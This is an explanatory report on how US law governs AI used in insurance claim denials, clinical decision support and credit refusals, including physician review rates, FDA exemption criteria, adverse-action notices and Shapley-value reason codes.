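| Rate of disagreement with the software | None of the statutes or rulings described above uses it as a test | Whether the software or the reviewer was right |

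Review times are most useful as a warning sign. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence against the insurer, because nobody can read a medical record that quickly. A legal minimum of, say, three minutes would be less useful. It would be too long for a claim with an obvious coding error and far too short for a stroke patient with 200 pages of notes, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it.

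Access to the record is probably the most important of the five, because a reviewer who sees only what the software saw can do little more than repeat its check. Cigna said its medical directors relied on codes, a coverage policy and "other basic information", which would probably not satisfy a law that requires them to consider the patient's history. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. But the doctor who rejected van Terheyden's first appeal cited his records, which shows the limits of this test.

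The UnitedHealth allegations bear most directly on the test of freedom to disagree. The federal rule in the table, 29 CFR 2590.715-2719, forbids plans from basing a reviewer's hiring, pay or dismissal on how likely the reviewer is to support refusals. The rule does not apply to Medicare Advantage. Where it does apply, an insurer could still pressure the staff who prepare the file, and the physician might then see only the case for ending care.

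### Why a low rate of disagreement proves little

How often physicians overturn the software cannot by itself show whether they are really reviewing its work. If they almost never do, a critic may conclude that they are not, but the insurer may answer that the software is almost always right.

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, each use software that recommends 1,000 refusals a month. At both companies, physicians overturn 20 of them, or 2%. Alder's software makes 20 mistakes a month, and its physicians read every file and catch them all. Birch's software makes 200 mistakes, and its physicians skim the files and catch 20. Birch wrongly refuses 180 patients a month, even though its physicians overturn refusals at the same rate as Alder's.

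The rate at which physicians disagree with the software is *d* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those mistakes that physicians catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they overturn. If *f* is zero, Alder's rate is 0.02 × 1 and Birch's is 0.2 × 0.1, so both are 0.02. A regulator who knows only *d* cannot work out *e*, *c* or *f*. A high rate could also come from either bad software or physicians who overturn good recommendations.

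To tell the companies apart, a regulator could ask independent physicians to review 100 of the refusals that each company upheld, without telling them what the software or the first physician had concluded. The reviewers should find no mistakes in Alder's sample and about 18 in Birch's. Real results would be less clear-cut, since competent physicians sometimes disagree about what care is necessary. The regulator could also require a forced-error test like the one AESIA suggests for the AI Act. Alder's physicians would catch nearly all of the planted mistakes, while Birch's would catch about one in ten.

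The audit logs that Colorado will require could show how often physicians disagree with the AI, but not how many mistakes everyone missed. To count those mistakes, someone has to reopen denials that nobody appealed. California's regulator could do this during its regular surveys of health plans.

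## When must a clinician check AI used in treating a patient?

No general federal rule requires clinicians to check an AI recommendation before acting on it, but a few states require them to review particular AI outputs. Federal law regulates some of the software and bans discrimination through its use. Malpractice law can make a clinician liable for a careless decision that harms a patient, whether or not the clinician used AI. US law controls an insurer's use of AI to refuse payment more directly than a doctor's use of AI in treatment.

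### When software escapes federal regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosis and treatment. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

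- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts from a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

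The fourth criterion concerns human review, but it is a condition for exempting the software, not a duty on the clinician. An oncologist who always picks the first drug on the list does not breach section 520. Her habit alone probably would not make the software a regulated device either, because that depends on what the software is for.

Two examples from the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), show how the criterion works. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains a transcript of the guidance.

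In the first, the software is exempt. It ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, based on her diagnosis, her demographics and a database of clinical studies. The oncologist can see which facts the software took from the record, how strong each study is and which studies best match this patient. The oncologist can also find the full reports and the warnings on each drug's label, and has time to look because the decision is not urgent.

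In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way. But it does not provide the full reports of the studies or identify the ones that best match the patient, so the psychiatrist cannot tell whether the evidence came from people like her patient. This software is a device, although its developer could probably make it exempt by adding the missing information.

Some software remains a device no matter how well it explains its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, remains a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm. The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that reads scans also remains a device, because it fails the first criterion.

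The FDA oversees software that clinicians cannot easily check, and the law relies on clinicians to check the rest. This division is sensible in principle, but the exemption depends on whether a clinician *can* review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor with 15 minutes for each patient may never open the studies behind it.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The agency still considers software a device if the software gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

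For example, the FDA will not enforce the rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted her risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would still oversee it.

Under the new policy, clinicians must still be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The policy also gives developers less security than an exemption would, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could enforce the rules later.

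In January, the FDA also removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but left at least one reference in place, according to National Law Review. The version of 29 January deleted a leftover reference. These changes probably make little practical difference, because the FDA still says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion.

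*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to make such significant changes without asking for public comment. The guidance is not binding, so a court could interpret the four criteria differently.

### What states require clinicians to review

Texas has one of the broadest state laws on clinicians' use of AI. *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis or to recommend treatment based on a patient's record. They must act within the scope of their licence, tell their patients they use AI, and review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

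The duty to review applies to records. A doctor must review appointment notes that AI drafts, but if AI only suggests a diagnosis on the screen and she writes her own notes, there may be no AI-made record to review.

An earlier version of the Texas bill would have required practitioners to check that all information they obtained through AI was accurate "for that patient" before they entered it in the record. The final law leaves the standard of review to the medical board and does not specify when the review must happen.

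The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. After three violations, a practitioner can also lose her licence.

In August 2025, the governor of Illinois signed a narrower but firmer law on AI in therapy. According to the American Medical Association, a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates. Professionals also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate with clients as a therapist would or detect their emotions. The law does not apply to physicians, so it requires a psychologist but not a psychiatrist to approve an AI-written treatment plan.

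Under California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. They do not need the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

If a patient asks through a hospital's website whether her cholesterol result is dangerous and AI drafts the answer, the hospital can send the draft immediately with a notice that AI wrote it, or have a nurse read it first and leave the notice out. Being able to leave out the notice gives hospitals a reason to review messages. But if the nurse skims 50 drafts and clicks "send" on each, the patients get neither a careful check nor a warning that AI wrote the answer. Requiring the notice in both cases might be better, although patients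 might then ignore it.

The laws of 2026 take different approaches. Silverboard and colleagues report that Maine now limits mental health professionals to using AI for administration and some supplementary tasks, and bars them from using it to make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with patients. In Maine, unlike in Illinois, a professional's approval would not make an AI treatment decision lawful. Delaware has prohibited licensing any AI agent as a doctor or nurse. This keeps the licence, and the responsibility that comes with it, with a person, but does not require anyone to review AI outputs.

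Utah is testing the opposite approach in a state-supervised pilot programme, where AI can renew certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a clinician's approval. The state's new law on insurers, however, leaves refusals to a person. One reason for the difference may be that a renewal continues treatment a clinician has already chosen. But a renewal can still harm a patient whose condition has changed, and a clinician might notice such a change.

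### The duty to look for discrimination

A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, requires health care organisations to look for discrimination in how they use certain tools. It applies to health programmes that receive funding from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which include most hospitals. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines these as any tools that support clinical decisions, so the rule covers paper checklists as well as AI models.

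Since May 2025, these organisations have also had continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The first duty covers many tools, because risk calculators commonly use age or sex. A hospital may be able to meet the second duty without removing the variable. For example, a heart-risk calculator would be much less accurate if it ignored age, so the hospital might keep age in and check whether the calculator works equally well for older and younger patients, or tell doctors when not to use it.

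The duty to search can miss tools that discriminate indirectly. Suppose a hospital uses past medical spending to predict who needs extra care. Spending does not measure race, so the hospital would not have to look for this tool, but the tool could underestimate the needs of groups who have had less access to care. The general ban on discrimination might still apply. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance* (La Cava, 2025) uses a simulation to illustrate how hard the rule is to interpret and follow, and proposes a standard guide for health systems.

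The regulation is still in force, but its future is less certain. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list section 92.210 among those parts and confirms that the other provisions still apply.

In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. This liability had covered practices that disadvantage one group, even unintentionally. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not amend section 92.210.

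It could still affect how HHS enforces the section, because the underlying statute takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. HHS might now pursue race cases only when it finds intent. That would exclude most biased software, since the bias usually comes from the data rather than from a wish to discriminate. But the duties to find and reduce risks do not mention intent, so the better reading is that hospitals must still carry them out.

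### Liability for following or overriding AI

Malpractice law applies the same test whether or not a clinician used AI. State laws vary, but a patient generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation.

If a doctor follows software that recommends twice the usual dose of a drug and the patient is harmed, she will need to show that a competent colleague could have made the same choice. The software's recommendation alone is unlikely to be enough. If she overrides the software and gives the usual dose, she is probably safe from liability, even if the higher dose would have worked better. She is in a worse position if the software recommends the usual dose and she doubles it, because the patient's lawyer can point out that she ignored a correct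 recommendation.

Price, Gerke and Cohen similarly argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, which protects patients from strange recommendations but also leads doctors to ignore some good ones. This could change as AI improves, because if most competent doctors come to rely on a tool, a doctor who ignores it may fall below the standard of care.

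Juries may be more sympathetic to doctors who follow AI than this suggests. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she gave the standard dose, and also if she followed the AI. But they read a short scenario, without the lawyers and expert witnesses of a real trial.

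The state review laws could also matter in these cases, because in many states breaking a safety law is evidence of negligence. If a Texas doctor never read an AI-written note that left out a penicillin allergy, and a colleague then prescribed penicillin, the patient's lawyer would probably cite SB 1188.

### Is the clinician the wrong person to blame?

Critics argue that review duties put the blame on the person least able to check the model. A doctor usually cannot inspect the training data or run her own tests, and her signature may help the developer avoid responsibility. The FDA exemption adds to this concern. It depends partly on a doctor being able to review the software's recommendations, so the developer can argue that she should have caught the mistake.

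The objection is right about some errors but not others. A doctor is well placed to notice that an AI-written note omits an allergy her patient has just mentioned, and probably better placed than the developer, who has never met the patient. It seems fair to hold her responsible for reading the note.

A clinician would have trouble noticing that a sepsis alarm misses more cases among women than among men. She might see only a few of these missed cases a year, and each could look like bad luck. A hospital could find the pattern by comparing hundreds of cases, and the developer could find it before selling the product.

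Federal policy does little to make developers responsible for these hidden errors. HHS rejected requests to make developers share liability under section 92.210, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A small practice must therefore make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by a tool, even though the tool's developer may know far more about it.

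The practice might also get less information in future. Federal rules have required developers of certified health record software to provide "model cards" describing the AI tools they supply (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). In December 2025, the HHS office in charge of those rules proposed removing the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). Perhaps few doctors read the cards during an appointment, but a hospital could use them when deciding which tool to buy. Also in December 2025, HHS asked the public how it should change its approach to clinical AI, including on liability (Mondaq, *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*).

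Malpractice law partly protects doctors from unfair blame, because it requires only reasonable care. A doctor who could not reasonably have spotted an error has a good defence. But if she wins, the patient may get nothing unless he can prove a case against the hospital or the developer. The developer may respond that it warned the doctor about the tool's limits, an argument that courts have long accepted from drug companies. When only testing across many patients would reveal an error, requiring hospitals and developers to do that testing would protect patients better than requiring the doctor to sign off again.

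## What must a US lender tell an applicant whom an AI model turned down?

The bank that turned down the woman's car loan did not need a person to review her application, but federal law requires it to explain the refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its Regulation B, the bank must give its main reasons. If the bank relied on a report from another company, such as a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the bank to name that company and disclose any credit score it used.

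### Which decisions require reasons

A refusal is the clearest case of adverse action. If an applicant asks for $20,000 and the bank's software offers $12,000, Regulation B treats the offer as a counteroffer. If she accepts it, the bank has taken no adverse action and owes her no reasons under ECOA. The same is true if she accepts a higher interest rate than she asked for. A lender whose model offers weak applicants worse terms instead of refusing them therefore avoids much of the duty to give reasons, although the FCRA may require a different notice about the rate.

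The duty also covers existing accounts. A card company whose software closes a customer's account or cuts her limit must tell her why, unless it makes the same change to substantially all accounts of that type or acts because she has missed payments on the account.

A lender usually has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It has 30 days after acting against an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. If the lender tells the applicant only that she can ask for reasons, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

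### Why a failing score is not a reason

Regulation B expressly rejects two explanations: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. A bank could send the second explanation to everyone below its cut-off, and none of them could use it to find a mistake or improve their chances.

The reasons must be specific, and under the official commentary they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the denial. The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

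The lender must name a factor even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender does not have to explain the connection or how the factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons beside checkboxes and leave a space for others. A lender that completes one properly meets the duty to state reasons. ECOA also protects lenders that follow official rules in good faith, and National Law Review reports that courts have applied this protection to notices that closely followed the forms' wording.

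The form's boxes suit traditional lending better than a model that draws on unusual data. Under the commentary, a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" if the model used a different one. The lender must change the form or write the true reason in the space for other reasons. A lender that ticked the nearest box would probably also lose the good-faith protection, because courts tend to deny it to those who ignore the conditions in official guidance.

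### The credit report notice

The FCRA notice concerns information the lender obtained from outside. In it, the lender must name the company that supplied the report and state that this company did not make the decision. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute any errors.

If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. The list is generally limited to four factors, with an exception when one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit (CFPB, 2024). Landlords, employers and insurers must also send this notice when they act against someone because of a consumer report.

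ECOA requires the principal reasons for the lender's own decision, so a list of the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy it. The lender may have bought that score from a credit bureau, and its decision may have depended on something else.

### An inadequate notice and an adequate one

Suppose three things counted most heavily against the woman in the bank's model. A company that sells rent records to lenders reported that she missed two rent payments in the past year. She had worked at her job for only four months, and the car she wanted to buy was 12 years old. The model also used her credit bureau score of 640, but the score mattered less.

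| What the bank must disclose | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons (ECOA) | "You did not reach our required score", with a tick beside "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" | Missed rent payments in the past year; length of employment; age of the vehicle |
| Credit score (FCRA) | None | 640 on a scale of 300 to 850, with its date and the company that supplied it |
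| Key factors in the score (FCRA) | None | Card balances close to their limits; short credit history |
| Sources of reports (FCRA) | "Third parties" | Names and contact details of the credit bureau and the rent-records company, and a statement that neither made the decision |
| Her rights (both laws) | An invitation to apply again | How to get free copies of the reports and dispute errors; a statement that ECOA bans discrimination, with the name of the federal agency that oversees the bank |

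The inadequate notice would lead her to look for a late card payment that never happened. The sample form has a suitable box for the length of her employment, but the nearest box for the car covers the value or type of collateral. She would have to guess whether the problem was the car's price, model or age.

The two lists in the adequate notice do not overlap. If the bank sent only the key factors, the applicant might spend a year paying down her cards and then be refused again because of the rent record.

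Her rights also depend on how the bank obtained that record, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out. If her landlord had told the bank directly about the missed payments, she would have no report to request or dispute. The bank would only have to tell her that she could ask in writing what kind of information it had used, though ECOA would still require it to give the missed rent as a reason.

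### Two withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars addressed to the authorities that enforce them. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it took the position that a lender using a complex or "black-box" model must still give the required reasons, even if it does not understand the model well enough to do so.

The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, addressed the sample forms and vague wording. In one example, a model rejects an applicant because of her profession. Telling her that her projected income is insufficient would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that profession predicts future income. In another, a lender cuts a customer's card limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to specify the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

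The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but lenders must still tell applicants why they were turned down. The 2023 circular stated that it had no power to impose legal requirements on lenders, and it took its main points from the commentary, which is still in force. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B makes an exception for models that nobody can explain, so a lender that cannot work out its reasons cannot give a lawful notice.

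The withdrawal matters most for the circular's examples, because they do not appear in the commentary. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, since the commentary accepts a reason as brief as "length of residence". The circular's reading still seems better, because an applicant knows her length of residence but cannot tell which of several hundred purchases counted against her.

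### The 2026 change to Regulation B

According to the Federal Register text, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amendments in force since 21 July 2026 cover disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They do not change the duty to give reasons.

Under a separate rule issued on 1 May, lenders will not have to include their reasons for denials in the data they report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule doesn't change business applicants' right to reasons, but regulators and researchers will find it harder to compare the reasons that different businesses receive.

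The most important July change for AI lending removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, much as HHS removed it from its Title VI regulations. Suppose the bank's use of rent records led it to refuse far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the old regulation, the bank could be liable even if it didn't intend this, unless the records served a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new regulation, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

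In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech on 16 November that "we need to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending", as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported. He also said that AI developers struggle to make their models explainable. If the warning is right, the factors in the woman's notice could put one group at a disadvantage even if the notice is accurate.

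The dispute over the rule is about what Congress meant. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text, unlike that of other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents rely on congressional reports from the 1970s, which endorsed a test based on effects, and on the roughly 50 years of regulation that followed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

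The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 to have the rule set aside. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Ballard Spahr, a law firm, says the timetable for deciding the case is lengthy. By 12 November, the bureau was urging the judge to uphold the rule and arguing that the challenge was mostly a policy disagreement, according to *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026).

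The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which announced the lawsuit, is helping to represent them.

Even if the challengers win, lenders may not be liable for what they did while the rule was in force. ECOA protects acts done in good faith and "in conformity" with a rule, including when the rule is later held invalid. National Law Review predicts that this protection will block many claims, but acknowledges the opposing argument that the new rule gives lenders no instructions on disparate impact to conform to.

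### Who can still enforce the duty

The CFPB remains the main federal regulator but has become much less active on fair lending. In 2025 it closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, or 76% of its total, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report*. About 12% of the closed actions concerned fair lending. The bureau also referred no lending discrimination cases to the Justice Department that year. An agency that examines fewer lenders will probably find fewer bad notices, though these figures do not count cases about notices.

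Applicants can enforce the ECOA duty themselves. The woman could sue the bank for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and the bank would have to pay her legal fees if she won. But she might find it hard to prove how much she lost because of a vague letter. A class action would spread the legal work over many applicants, although ECOA caps its punitive damages at the lower of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth, a small sum for a large bank.

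Regulation B also excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it. A software fault that briefly printed the wrong reasons might qualify. A lender that chose a poor method for identifying reasons and used it for years would have a much weaker excuse.

The FCRA notice is harder for applicants to enforce. Most courts have held that individuals cannot sue over a missing or defective one, which leaves enforcement to public authorities.

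State attorneys general can enforce both federal laws as well as their own states' laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included unfair effects of its AI underwriting on Black and Hispanic applicants. The 2026 rule does not prevent similar cases under state law. Illinois has since enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions, according to Ballard Spahr. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical guide from the National Consumer Law Center, also lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes.

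From January 2027, California's financial regulator must routinely check mortgage lenders' compliance with anti-discrimination laws, generally at least once every four years for the banks and credit unions covered. Legal 500's *California Enacts AB 801, The Fair Lending Examination Act* (2026) reports that the checks will include ECOA and Regulation B. The checks are limited to mortgages, so they will not help the woman with the car loan.

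Bank supervisors have exclusive federal authority to enforce these laws against banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less. Barr told a conference that the Federal Reserve enforces consumer laws at the smaller institutions it supervises and assesses risks at the largest banks, according to NCRC's transcript, *Michael Barr* (2026). Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations. The supervisors of nonbank lenders are mostly state agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission can also bring cases against those lenders.

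### Do reasons help if nobody reviews the decision?

According to the CFPB, the notice should help prevent and expose discrimination, and help applicants understand a refusal, improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes. Giving reasons alone serves some of these purposes much better than others.

The reasons in a notice are most useful for telling an applicant what to change. The woman could choose a newer car, or apply again after a year in her job. Her notice would be more useful if the bank told her how new the car must be or how long she must wait, but Regulation B does not require this. She may fix one of the problems and still be turned down.

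Correcting a mistake is harder. If the rent record is wrong, she should spot the error from the notice, because she knows she paid. She can dispute it, and the company that holds the record generally has 30 days to investigate. *Can Technology Mess Up Your Credit?* (Pullen, 2026) warns that companies commonly dismiss disputes as frivolous unless the consumer has prepared them meticulously. People who pay rent in cash may have no proof to send. If she wins, the company must correct the record, but the bank does not have to reconsider the loan. She has to apply again, and by then someone else may have bought the car.

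The applicant has even less help if the bank itself made the mistake. Suppose its software misread her payslip, as the German bank's payslip reader did, and recorded a tenth of her income. The bank could truthfully give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason, because that is what the model considered. It would not have to state the income figure it used. If she suspected an error and called, federal law would not require anyone at the bank to check her file. A right to human review would help most in cases like this, and Colorado will add one for many lending decisions in 2027.

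The stated reasons also do little to help applicants detect discrimination. The woman sees only her own notice, so she cannot tell whether the bank approved a man with the same rent record, or whether missed rent counts against one group far more often than another. A human reviewer who looked only at her file could not tell either. Finding out requires comparing many applications, which an examiner can do and a lawyer may be able to do during a lawsuit. Since July, even a clear pattern of unequal results has been less useful under federal credit law without evidence of intent.

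The best argument for requiring lenders to give reasons is that it can change what they do before they refuse anyone. To give true reasons, a bank has to know which factors its model relies on. It may then drop a factor it would be embarrassed to print in a letter, such as where a customer shops, or decide not to buy a model whose refusals it cannot explain. This can happen even if nobody reviews the decisions and applicants don't read their letters, but the bank needs a reliable way to identify the factors behind each refusal.

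## How are the reasons for a refusal drawn from a model?

A lender usually finds the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's record with other people's and working out which differences lowered her score the most. On a simple scorecard, this takes only subtraction. With a machine-learning model, the lender has to do more arithmetic and make several choices, which can change the reasons given in the refusal letter.

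### Subtracting points on a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender scores card use, account age and recent credit inquiries, with more points for using less of a card's limit, and refuses anyone with fewer than 115 points. One applicant scores 65 in total and is refused.

The official commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender to pick the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

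| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Account age | 15 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 |

The top reason for refusing her is card use if the lender compares her with applicants who barely passed, and account age if it compares her with all applicants. Both reasons are correct, and the lender may give either. It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

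With three factors, the choice of comparison hardly matters, because the lender can list them all and the commentary does not ask it to rank them. The choice matters more on a scorecard with 15 factors, because a lender that stops at four reasons, as the commentary suggests, could give different reasons depending on the comparison.

### Shapley values for factors that interact

Both comparisons need a separate number of points for each factor. Many newer credit models do not produce separate points, because the effect of each factor depends on the others. High card use might add little risk for someone who has always paid on time but a lot for someone who has just missed a payment.

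Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.10 for an applicant with neither high card use nor a recent late payment, 0.20 with high card use alone, 0.15 with a late payment alone, and 0.45 with both. Separately, the two factors add 0.10 and 0.05. Together they add 0.35, so the lender has to decide how to divide the remaining 0.20 between them.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution when the factors are added one at a time, in every possible order. If A comes first, it raises the risk by 0.10. If it comes after B, it raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.45, or by 0.30, so its average contribution is 0.20. B contributes 0.05 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after A, which averages 0.15. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.35.

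For a model with *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *k* is

*φ*(*k*) = Σ (*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*))

The sum covers every set *S* of factors that leaves out *k*, including the empty set. The number of factors in *S* is *s*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when only those factors take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. With two factors, each fraction is one half.

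Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted this method to credit refusals at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. They prefer to use the logarithm of the odds of default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. In the example above, using that scale would raise A's share of the total from 57% to 59%.

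The calculation requires a prediction for every combination of factors, or about a million predictions for 20 factors. Nair and colleagues consider that manageable and suggest grouping factors if there are more.

### Choosing the baseline

Calculating Shapley values involves comparing the model's predictions with and without a factor, such as the age of an account. Every account has an age, so in practice the lender replaces the applicant's value with one from a reference record, called the baseline. The Shapley values then explain the difference between the prediction for the applicant and the prediction for the baseline.

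Nair and colleagues discuss several baselines. A lender could compare the applicant with very strong values for every factor, or with the median values. It could also find the smallest change that would have got her approved, perhaps counting only factors she can alter. That would be the most useful comparison for her, but the baseline would differ for every applicant, which the lender might find hard to explain to customers.

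In one paper's illustration, the baseline has a predicted default risk of 1.6%, although the lender would approve anyone with a risk of up to 25%. The reasons given to a refused applicant with a risk of 29.4% therefore describe how she differs from someone far safer than the lender requires.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and should help her see where she fell short. The argument is persuasive, and the baseline matches one of the commentary's two methods. But the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so a lender that ignored the paper's advice would not necessarily break the law.

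Even when the baseline consists of applicants who only just passed, the choice of which ones to use can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a model to predict default. They ran the simulation five times and took 400 refused applicants from each run. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed, first choosing the 50 at random and then choosing those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of applicants.

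The model's errors mattered much less. The data were simulated, so Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true risk formula. Using it instead of the trained model left the leading reason unchanged for about 93% of applicants.

Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available card limit. Compared with randomly chosen people, the applicant's leading reason for refusal was late payment, because those people also used 53% on average but fewer of them had paid late. The leading reason became card borrowing when the comparison was with similar people, who had all paid late but used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

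They leave the choice between the two groups to the lender. The random group seems closer to the commentary, which refers to the average for applicants near the pass mark and does not mention similarity. But a lender could defend either group, so it could try both and keep the one that gave less awkward reasons. Choosing the group before looking at any results would guard against this.

### Factors that overlap

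Credit records often measure the same thing several times. In the illustration by Nair and colleagues, another refused applicant had paid late on several accounts. The model used two counts of overdue accounts and the total amount overdue. Taken separately, these accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the difference from the baseline, and the age of the applicant's credit history accounted for 27%. In a letter with four reasons, three would have been about late payments.

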